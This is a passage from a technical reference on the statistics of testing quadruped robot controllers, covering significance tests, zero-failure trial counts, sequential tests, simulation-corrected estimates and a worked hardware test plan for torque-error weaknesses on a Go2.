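The two intervals overlap between 70% and 74%, but requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference. For the true rates to be equal, one estimate would have to be much too high and the other much too low, which is less likely than either error alone. Two independent margins of 15 points therefore give a margin of about 21 points for the difference, not 30. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, a method for ranking robot controllers, also warn that comparing confidence intervals tends to leave more ties than testing the difference directly.

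Fisher's exact test is one direct method. The two controllers had 11 failures in 40 pulls. If they were equally good, those 11 failures would be split at random between two groups of 20. The chance that the first group would get two or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}}{\binom{40}{11}} \approx 0.015$$

Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 7 to 57 percentage points, calculated by Newcombe's method from the two Wilson intervals.

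Wu and colleagues compared their controller with four others, which raises the chance that at least one comparison passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by four, giving 0.0125. The comparison with CTS would then fail, while the other three, with p-values of about 0.002 or less, would pass. Holm's procedure is less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.0125, the next against 0.0167, then 0.025 and finally 0.05, and stops at the first that fails. All four comparisons, including CTS, pass under this procedure.

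*AnyRank* extends this idea. When it settles one comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the permitted error to the others, and it runs more trials of the controllers that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than Bonferroni. Small differences still took many trials to detect. After 5,106 trials of seven robot-arm controllers, it couldn't separate the best five, whose average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46.

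The number of trials needed to compare two controllers depends largely on how much their survival rates differ. A tester needs about 25 trials per controller for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 55%, and about 200 per controller for the same chance of detecting one between 90% and 80%.

### Showing that falls are rare

If a robot's true fall rate is p, the chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials without a fall to bring that chance down to 5%:

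$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a robot's fall rate is below 1%, 299 trials without a fall are needed. In general, n trials without a fall rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

| Fall rate to rule out | Trials needed with no falls | Trials needed with one fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
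| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

At two minutes per trial, 299 trials take about ten hours and 2,995 take about 100. The tester has to choose between the last two columns before starting, because extending a no-falls test after the first fall gives an unreliable robot two chances to pass.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If all 299 trials were pushes on a dry laboratory floor, they don't give an upper bound for the fall rate on wet tiles.

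### What counts as one trial

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Wu and colleagues' stair result of "85/85" may not meet this assumption, because the 85 appears to count steps, and they don't state how many separate climbs the robot made.

If the figure meant 85 independent climbs without a fall, it would rule out a fall rate above 3.5% per climb. If it describes one climb of 85 steps, it is one successful trial and rules out hardly anything, because a robot that completed only 5% of its climbs would produce the same result one time in 20.

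Treating each step as an independent trial doesn't help, because the limit would then be 3.5% per step, and a robot with that fall rate would complete all 85 steps only 5% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because the robot walks on the same tiles with the same battery charge, and a stumble on one step affects its balance on the next.

Trials from the same session also tend to resemble one another. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

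$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

where m is the number of trials per session and r is the correlation between results within a session. With ten sessions of 30 pushes and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 trials are worth about 77. If the robot never fell, they would rule out a fall rate of roughly 4%, not 1%.

Repeating trials from a few fixed starting points has a similar effect. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) ran 50 towel-folding trials per controller on robot arms, ten from each of five starting positions. Their 100 trials of putting a carrot on a plate each used a newly sampled scene. The towel-folding trials measure performance at those five positions well but give little information about others. Similarly, 299 trials on one Go2 support a claim about that robot more than about every Go2.

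Wear and motor heat make later trials differ from earlier ones. If a tester runs 20 pushes with controller A and then 20 with controller B, B runs with warmer motors and more worn feet. Alternating between the controllers spreads these changes evenly across both. *WorldGuide* (2026), a study of robot arms, reports 20 trials per task for each controller, interleaved under the same lighting and object layouts.

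An operator can also bias the results without meaning to, by pushing a favourite controller more gently or waiting until the robot looks steady. A random schedule drawn up in advance removes the choice of when and where to push, and an operator who doesn't know which controller is running can't favour one. Discarding trials selectively can bias the results just as much. Suppose a tester needs 299 trials in a row without a fall and restarts the count after each fall, blaming a loose cable or a bad push. A robot that falls in 1% of trials will eventually pass, on average after about 1,900 trials and 19 falls.

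### Stopping early

With ordinary tests, stopping as soon as the answer looks clear is a mistake, because results fluctuate and a tester who checks after every trial has many chances to take a lucky streak for a real difference. Snyder and colleagues simulated applying Barnard's test, a common alternative to Fisher's, after every trial. The false positive rate for equally good controllers exceeded the test's stated error rate.

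Sequential tests solve this problem by spreading the permitted error over the whole experiment. In Snyder and colleagues' STEP method, the tester sets a maximum number of trials in advance. If the maximum is 50 and the permitted error is 5%, the test can use at most 1 of those 5 percentage points by the tenth trial, so it requires much stronger evidence at that stage.

In the towel-folding experiment, one controller succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP and two older sequential methods would have settled the comparison after 17 to 23 trials per controller, less than half the number run. For a quadruped, fewer trials would also mean fewer falls and repairs.

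Early stopping does not help when success rates are close. In the carrot experiment, the same controller succeeded in 59% of trials with one mix of distracting objects and 68% with another. None of the three methods had reached a decision after 100 trials per mix. Snyder and colleagues calculated that confirming a difference of that size would require allowing up to about 500.

Graded scores can shorten a comparison further, because recording how well the robot did gives more information than a pass or fail. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to such scores. Its main reported savings, up to 50% of trials on hardware and 70% in simulation, come from pass-or-fail results, so they show the benefit of stopping early rather than of graded scores. On a quadruped, the score might be the largest tilt after a push. But a controller that tilts less on average may still fall more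 often, so falls must be counted to support a claim about them.

### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, while physical trials are unbiased but few. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two in a method called SureSim. They run many simulations, then use a small number of paired trials, in which the real and simulated robots face the same condition, to correct the bias:

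$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average score over N extra simulations. In the second, Y is the real score in a paired trial and f is the simulated score for the same condition. If the simulator overestimates the real score by the same amount in every condition, the second term removes the error completely.

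The correction is essential. SureSim adapts a statistical method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which also reports results from using predictions without correction. In every example, the resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, give the variance of an estimate of this kind. In the notation above, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

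whereas the average of n real trials alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n. More simulations shrink only the first term. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less from trial to trial than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a photograph and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. For the analysis, they repeatedly drew 60 of the objects as paired trials and added up to 700 simulations of other objects. The first controller they tested gave these averages:

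- **Real score in the paired trials:** 0.246
- **Simulated score in the paired trials:** 0.188
- **Simulated score for the extra objects:** 0.174

The corrected estimate is 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232. The real scores had a variance of 0.104, so 60 real trials alone give an estimate with a variance of 0.104/60, or 0.0017. The paired differences had a variance of 0.054, which contributes 0.054/60, or 0.0009. The 700 simulations add at most 0.0002, for a total of 0.0011. By this formula, 60 paired trials are about as precise as 95 real trials alone.

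The published savings are smaller, about 25% of the hardware trials for this controller and 20% for a second one. The 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are valid for any number of trials, without assuming that averages follow a bell curve, which probably reduces the savings somewhat.

The benefit disappeared when they tested the second controller only from easier starting positions. It averaged 0.983 in real trials, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029. Adding simulation would therefore have roughly doubled the variance, and none of their methods did better than real trials alone. A dependable quadruped will probably have the same problem, because a robot that nearly always succeeds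 has little variation in its scores for a simulator to predict.

### The test on a physical quadruped

A related method reduces the simulator's influence when it predicts poorly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, which becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

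where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. With plenty of simulations, the share of physical trials saved is about ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb and warns that such formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 real results. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the trials, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%.

Luo, Yang and colleagues tried this on a real quadruped. They gave it 200 speed commands, measured how well it followed each one for two seconds, and repeated the same commands in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.07, so 400 more simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

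They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculated that 145 paired runs would now be as informative as 200 real runs alone, but including the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195. The measured variance fell by about 6%, which is consistent with this smaller saving. The method would save more runs if the same model could be used for later tests.

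*X4Val* is designed for that kind of reuse. Its prediction model can learn from older controllers, other robots or unpaired simulations. In tests on self-driving cars and robot arms, it reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. The final correction still needs real trials of the current controller that were not used to train the model.

Badithela and colleagues criticise the *Sim2Val* method because it estimates its variance from the paired trials. With few pairs, the estimate can be too low, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. In their tests, the intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations. SureSim avoids this problem but produces wider intervals when high confidence isn't needed.

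### Why simulation saves little when falls are rare

A robot's real fall rate equals its simulated fall rate, plus the rate of missed failures, minus the rate of spurious failures (both introduced at the start of this reference). In the invented table of 100 conditions, that is 30 + 6 − 12 = 24. Millions of simulations can measure the simulated fall rate precisely, but only physical trials can put an upper limit on the rate of missed failures. To show that missed failures occur in fewer than 1% of conditions, a tester needs 299 paired trials without one. Showing that the real fall rate is below 1% without using simulation would take the same number of physical trials without a fall.

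Small paired tests can also give false confidence. If a robot falls in 1% of trials, 60 paired trials have a 55% chance of containing no falls. If the simulated robot never falls either, every difference is zero and so is the estimated variance. A simple formula would then give a fall rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in *Pro-Active Inference*, which studied surveys and other data rather than robots. They added a correction that widens the intervals when there are few real results.

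Some failures are rarer still. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 runs for a Go2 controller. At that rate, 50 physical runs have a 98% chance of including no failure.

The study's remedy is importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each resulting failure less weight:

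$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{fall}_i]$$

Each fall in condition s has a weight of p/q, where p is how often s occurs in use and q is how often the tester chooses it. Suppose wet tiles make up 1% of a robot's walking, but a tester uses them for half of 200 trials. Each fall on wet tiles then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the robot falls 30 times on wet tiles and never on dry floor, the estimated fall rate is 30 × 0.02/200, or 0.3%.

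Random sampling would put only about two of 200 trials on wet tiles, so deliberately running more there gives a much better estimate of the fall rate on wet tiles. But a hundred trials on dry floor without a fall are still consistent with a fall rate of up to 3% there. Since dry floor makes up 99% of the walking, the true overall rate could be ten times the estimate. If testers use a simulator to decide which conditions are dangerous, they will run the fewest trials in the conditions where the simulator missed failures.

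## A test plan from a simulated failure to a hardware claim

A search that topples a simulated robot can lead to four kinds of claim, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Differential evolution finds more damaging torque errors on Ant than random search does. | Repeated searches on the same model with equal computing budgets |
| Weakness | This Go2, with this controller, falls when its motors have this pattern of errors. | Repeated falls on the robot with the errors, and few or none without them |
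| Comparison | Controller A withstands torque errors better than controller B on this Go2. | Trials of both controllers on the robot, under conditions that favour neither |
| Rate | This Go2 falls in fewer than 1% of walks under stated conditions. | Hundreds of trials drawn at random from those conditions |

A method claim concerns only software and a simulated body, so it needs no robot. The other three are about a physical machine.

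A tester can support a weakness claim with hand-picked conditions, because the claim is only that the robot falls under them. Hand-picked conditions would invalidate a rate claim, and they can bias a comparison. If a search targeted controller A, it found A's worst cases, and controller B will probably look better on them. A fair comparison runs an equally large search against each controller, then tests both controllers on the conditions from both searches and on random conditions. If A wins only on the conditions found by targeting B, the tester can't claim that A is more robust.

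### What official bodies require of a simulation

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires engineers to record what a model is for and how closely it must agree with reality. They then compare the model with measurements and record its "domain of validation", the range of inputs over which the agreement is good enough. Anyone who uses the model outside that range must state in a warning which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect on the results.

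Most failure searches would need such a warning. For example, if engineers have checked a Go2 model only against recordings of fault-free walking, every simulated fall caused by a 30% torque error is outside the domain of validation.

NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires a sound concept of the system, level 2 agreement with data from a similar system, level 3 agreement with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 agreement with measurements across its full range of operation. For a claim about a Go2, Ant would hardly reach level 1, recordings from a Go1 might reach level 2, and laboratory recordings of the Go2 itself might reach level 3. NASA sets no minimum level but requires engineers to report the level with their results.

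The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a manufacturer to justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results, find the parameters that affect the output most, and add safety margins that reflect the remaining uncertainty. The manufacturer must also search for inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically. For a quadruped, this would mean looking for gaits with jittering or sliding feet before trusting any result about falls. The approval authority may run its own physical tests.

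In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible and provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of one of the drafts, describes a "safety assurance" approach that doesn't rely on explicit performance metrics. NASA and the EU likewise set no universal figure for how closely a simulation must match reality, so developers have to choose one and justify it.

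The road rules don't cover quadrupeds, and the standards that would cover them are unfinished. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is a draft for robots that need active control to stay balanced, including quadrupeds. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots that an operator steers the whole time. It would therefore cover a Go2 that patrols a factory by itself, but not one that a worker steers the whole time by remote control. The original proposal, in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, explains that ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes dynamically stable robots, while its standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

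ASTM International, an American standards organisation, has a subcommittee on legged robots whose scope includes quadrupeds. The subcommittee began a project on push tests in June 2023. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* listed no active standards and only one proposal, the push-test project.

| Rule or project | Status | Does it apply to quadrupeds? |
|---|---|---|
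| NASA standard | approved March 2024 | only in NASA's own work, or where a contract requires it |
| EU regulation on automated vehicles | adopted August 2022 | no, road vehicles only |
| UN regulations on automated driving | adopted June 2026 | no, road vehicles only |
| ISO 25785-1 | committee draft in June 2026 | yes, once published, for self-directed robots on industrial sites |
| ASTM push tests | still a work item in February 2026 | yes, once published |

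For now, quadruped testers can adopt the most useful practices from NASA and the EU, such as defining a simulation's purpose and acceptable error before using it.

### Writing down the claim

Suppose an engineer has one robot the size of a Go2 and a trained controller that sends target angles to a PD loop. The engineer wants to know whether the torque attack on Ant reveals anything about this robot. The results in this example are invented.

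The engineer first drafts a claim that constant torque errors of no more than 20% per motor can make this robot fall when it moves at 0.5 metres per second on a dry, level laboratory floor. The written plan also fixes the controller version, the load, and the permitted range of battery charge and motor temperature. In both the simulator and the hardware tests, a fall means that the trunk touches the floor or tilts by more than 45 degrees. A pattern of errors counts as a weakness only if the robot falls in at least eight of ten runs with the errors and at most one of ten runs without them.

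Before any search, the engineer needs software access to the torque that leaves the PD loop, because the errors can't be applied on hardware without it. The robot must also already walk reliably with healthy motors. If it falls in three of ten ordinary runs, the engineer has to fix that first.

### Repeating the search on a model of the robot

The engineer then fits a simulated Go2 to recordings from this particular robot and checks it against held-out recordings. Some of the held-out recordings should come from walks with mild torque errors of about 10%, so that the model is validated at least part of the way towards the conditions of the search.

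The search now varies 12 numbers instead of Ant's eight. Otomo and colleagues used 15 candidates per joint, which gives 180 candidates per generation for 12 joints. At 100 runs per candidate, 30 generations take 540,000 runs, or about 132 batches on a simulator that runs 4,096 robots at once.

The score should also change, because a lower reward on Ant didn't necessarily mean a fall. For each pattern of errors δ, the adversary can instead maximise

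$$S(\delta) = \frac{\text{falls}}{100} + 0.01\,\frac{\bar\theta_{\max}}{90^\circ}$$

where θ̄_max is the largest tilt in each run, capped at 90 degrees and averaged over the 100 runs. The tilt term is worth at most as much as one fall, so it only decides between patterns that cause equal numbers of falls. Without it, the search would have nothing to work with at the start, when every pattern may score zero.

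The engineer runs the search with limits of 10, 20, 30 and 50%. Two more searches fill gaps in the Ant study. One allows only weaker motors, and the other gives all 12 motors the same error.

If nothing topples the simulated robot even at 50%, the plan stops here. The Ant result has not carried over to this robot and controller. This is quite possible, because the PD loop absorbs part of a torque error. The engineer still couldn't claim that the robot is robust. If falls begin only at 30%, the engineer has to drop the draft claim about 20% but can continue with a claim about larger errors.

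### Comparing the limits with real motors

In the example, the simulated falls begin at 20%. Whether that matters depends on how far real motors stray from their specifications.

A simple test is to hang a 2-kilogram weight from a lever 0.2 metres long, which loads the joint with 3.9 newton-metres. The engineer raises and lowers the weight slowly and averages the commanded torque over the two directions, which largely cancels the friction. If the average is 4.2 newton-metres, the motor delivers about 93% of the commanded torque.

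Suppose the 12 motors range from −7% to +5%. Another motor from the same population has a 2 in 13 chance of falling outside that range, so 10% is a safer working limit than 7%. The engineer should repeat the measurement with hot motors and a low battery.

Normal variation between motors doesn't reach 20%, so the engineer can no longer suggest that a healthy robot might fall in this way. The claim now covers only robots with a fault, such as a damaged motor or a wrong torque constant in the motor's electronics. If no known fault could produce the pattern the search found, the weakness may still be real but has little practical importance. If the simulated falls had begun at 8%, the engineer would have had reason to warn users without waiting for the remaining steps.

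### Replaying in a second simulator

The search at 20% finds 40 clearly different patterns that topple the simulated robot. The engineer replays these and 40 patterns that the robot survived in a second physics engine, using the same measured masses, delays and motor limits.

Suppose 28 of the 40 failures also occur in the second engine. The other 12 probably depend on something the engines handle differently, such as foot contact. A few of these should still go on the hardware list, because the second engine may be the one that is wrong. The engineer should also include any pattern that passed in the original simulator but failed in the second, since it may be a real failure that the original simulator didn't reproduce.

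If none of the 40 failures recurs, the engineer should find out why before risking the robot. The cause may be a single contact setting. Until then, the result supports only a claim about the search and the simulator that produced it.

### Trials on the robot

The engineer prepares 100 conditions to test on hardware. Twenty are patterns from the search that topple the robot in the original simulator. Another 20 are near misses, made by shrinking the errors in those patterns until the simulated robot stays up. The remaining 60 have errors drawn at random between −20% and +20%. The engineer runs each condition once, in random order.

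| Conditions | Result in the original simulator | Runs | Falls on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the search | fell | 20 | 12 |
| Near misses | stayed up | 20 | 3 |
| Random | fell | 2 | 1 |
| Random | stayed up | 58 | 2 |

The robot reproduced 12 of the 20 failures from the search (60%, 95% confidence interval 39% to 78%). If it had survived all 20, the engineer would have had to drop the claim that the robot is vulnerable to these patterns.

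The 100 runs together include 13 failures in both simulation and hardware, nine spurious failures, five missed failures and 73 conditions that the robot survived in both. The simulator then appears to detect 13 of 18 real falls, or 72%. But the engineer chose most of the conditions that caused those falls because the simulated robot had fallen in them. In the random trials, the simulator predicted only one of the three real falls. Three falls are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they are a fairer indication than the 72% of how often the simulator may miss a fall. The engineer should therefore report the four outcomes separately for the random and the selected conditions.

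To test the weakness claim, the engineer takes the pattern that looks most reliable and alternates ten runs with the errors and ten without. The robot falls in nine of the runs with errors and in none of the runs without them. This meets the standard set at the start, so the claim holds for this pattern, robot and controller.

The random trials are too few to estimate the fall rate precisely. Three falls in 60 runs are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 2% to 14%, so claiming "less than 10%" would be premature. The rate would also apply only to robots with random torque errors of up to 20%, not to healthy ones. If random errors had made the robot fall about as often as the patterns from the search did, the engineer would have found that the robot tolerates torque errors poorly in general, rather than that a few combinations are dangerous.

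### Harnesses, early stops and damage

With the ten pairs of extra runs, the plan takes 120 hardware runs and produces 27 falls. At two minutes per run, the walking takes four hours, but repairs could take much longer if a leg breaks, as one did in Chen and colleagues' push tests.

A slack rope from an overhead rail prevents most of the damage, but it can also hold up a robot that would have fallen. A force sensor in the rope shows when this happens. On a 15-kilogram robot, the engineer might set a force limit of 7 newtons, about 5% of the robot's weight. If the rope pulls harder than that before the trunk reaches 45 degrees, the engineer should record the outcome as unknown.

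The 45-degree limit should be an angle from which this controller has never recovered. Operators will sometimes stop a run before the robot reaches it, as happened in the ANYmal test. The simplest safeguard is to score these runs once as falls and once as non-falls. A conclusion that holds under both scorings doesn't depend on the operator's judgement. For example, if four of the 12 falls in the search group were early stops, the number of reproduced failures is between eight and 12 out of 20.

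Operators may help the robot reach its starting point. Weng and colleagues note that this is normal in vehicle testing too, where a driver or a steering robot brings the car up to speed before the test begins. The plan should state when the help ends. For example, the software could switch on the torque errors only after the robot has held its commanded speed for three strides without support.

Extra torque also heats the motors, so the plan should set a motor temperature at which all runs stop. After any repair, the engineer should repeat the joint recordings used to fit the model. If the fitted values have changed much, the engineer should analyze the later runs separately.

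Before the first run, the engineer should publish a dated file listing every test condition, each simulator's prediction, and the only acceptable reasons for discarding a run, such as a lost radio link or the wrong error pattern. Someone who doesn't know whether the robot fell should decide which runs to discard, and the final report should include the number discarded. If anyone retrains the controller partway through, the hardware trials start again.

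Exact records of the simulations also matter. The European Union's regulation requires carmakers to keep every simulator version that produced data for certification, and to be able to rerun simulations that use randomness with identical results. Doing the same for a quadruped means saving the random seeds and contact settings along with the controller.

### The objection that hardware trials cost too much

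Researchers who study search methods can reasonably object that they shouldn't need this test plan. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that hardware costs, dependence on people and the difficulty of automation limit real-world data collection, and that simulated experiments are repeatable to a degree that physical ones aren't. Comparing two optimisers fairly may take hundreds of thousands of controlled runs, and a hundred runs on a Go2 would do little to show which is better.

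The objection is right about method claims. Otomo and colleagues didn't need a physical robot to show that differential evolution beat random search on Ant. But only hardware trials give direct evidence of a physical robot's weaknesses, its fall rate or which of its controllers is more robust, even when there are good reasons to skip them.

One search method may find more failures than another because it is better at exploiting errors in the simulator's contact physics, and that advantage could disappear on a real robot. A simulated comparison can therefore show that a method finds more failures on Ant, but not that it finds more weaknesses in legged robots.

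The amount of testing needed also depends on the claim. Showing a single weakness took ten pairs of runs in the example, or about 40 minutes of walking, while a claim about a failure rate can take hundreds of trials. A group without a robot could run its search on a model of a commercial quadruped and publish the error patterns, controller and simulator settings. A laboratory that has the robot could then replay those patterns on it.
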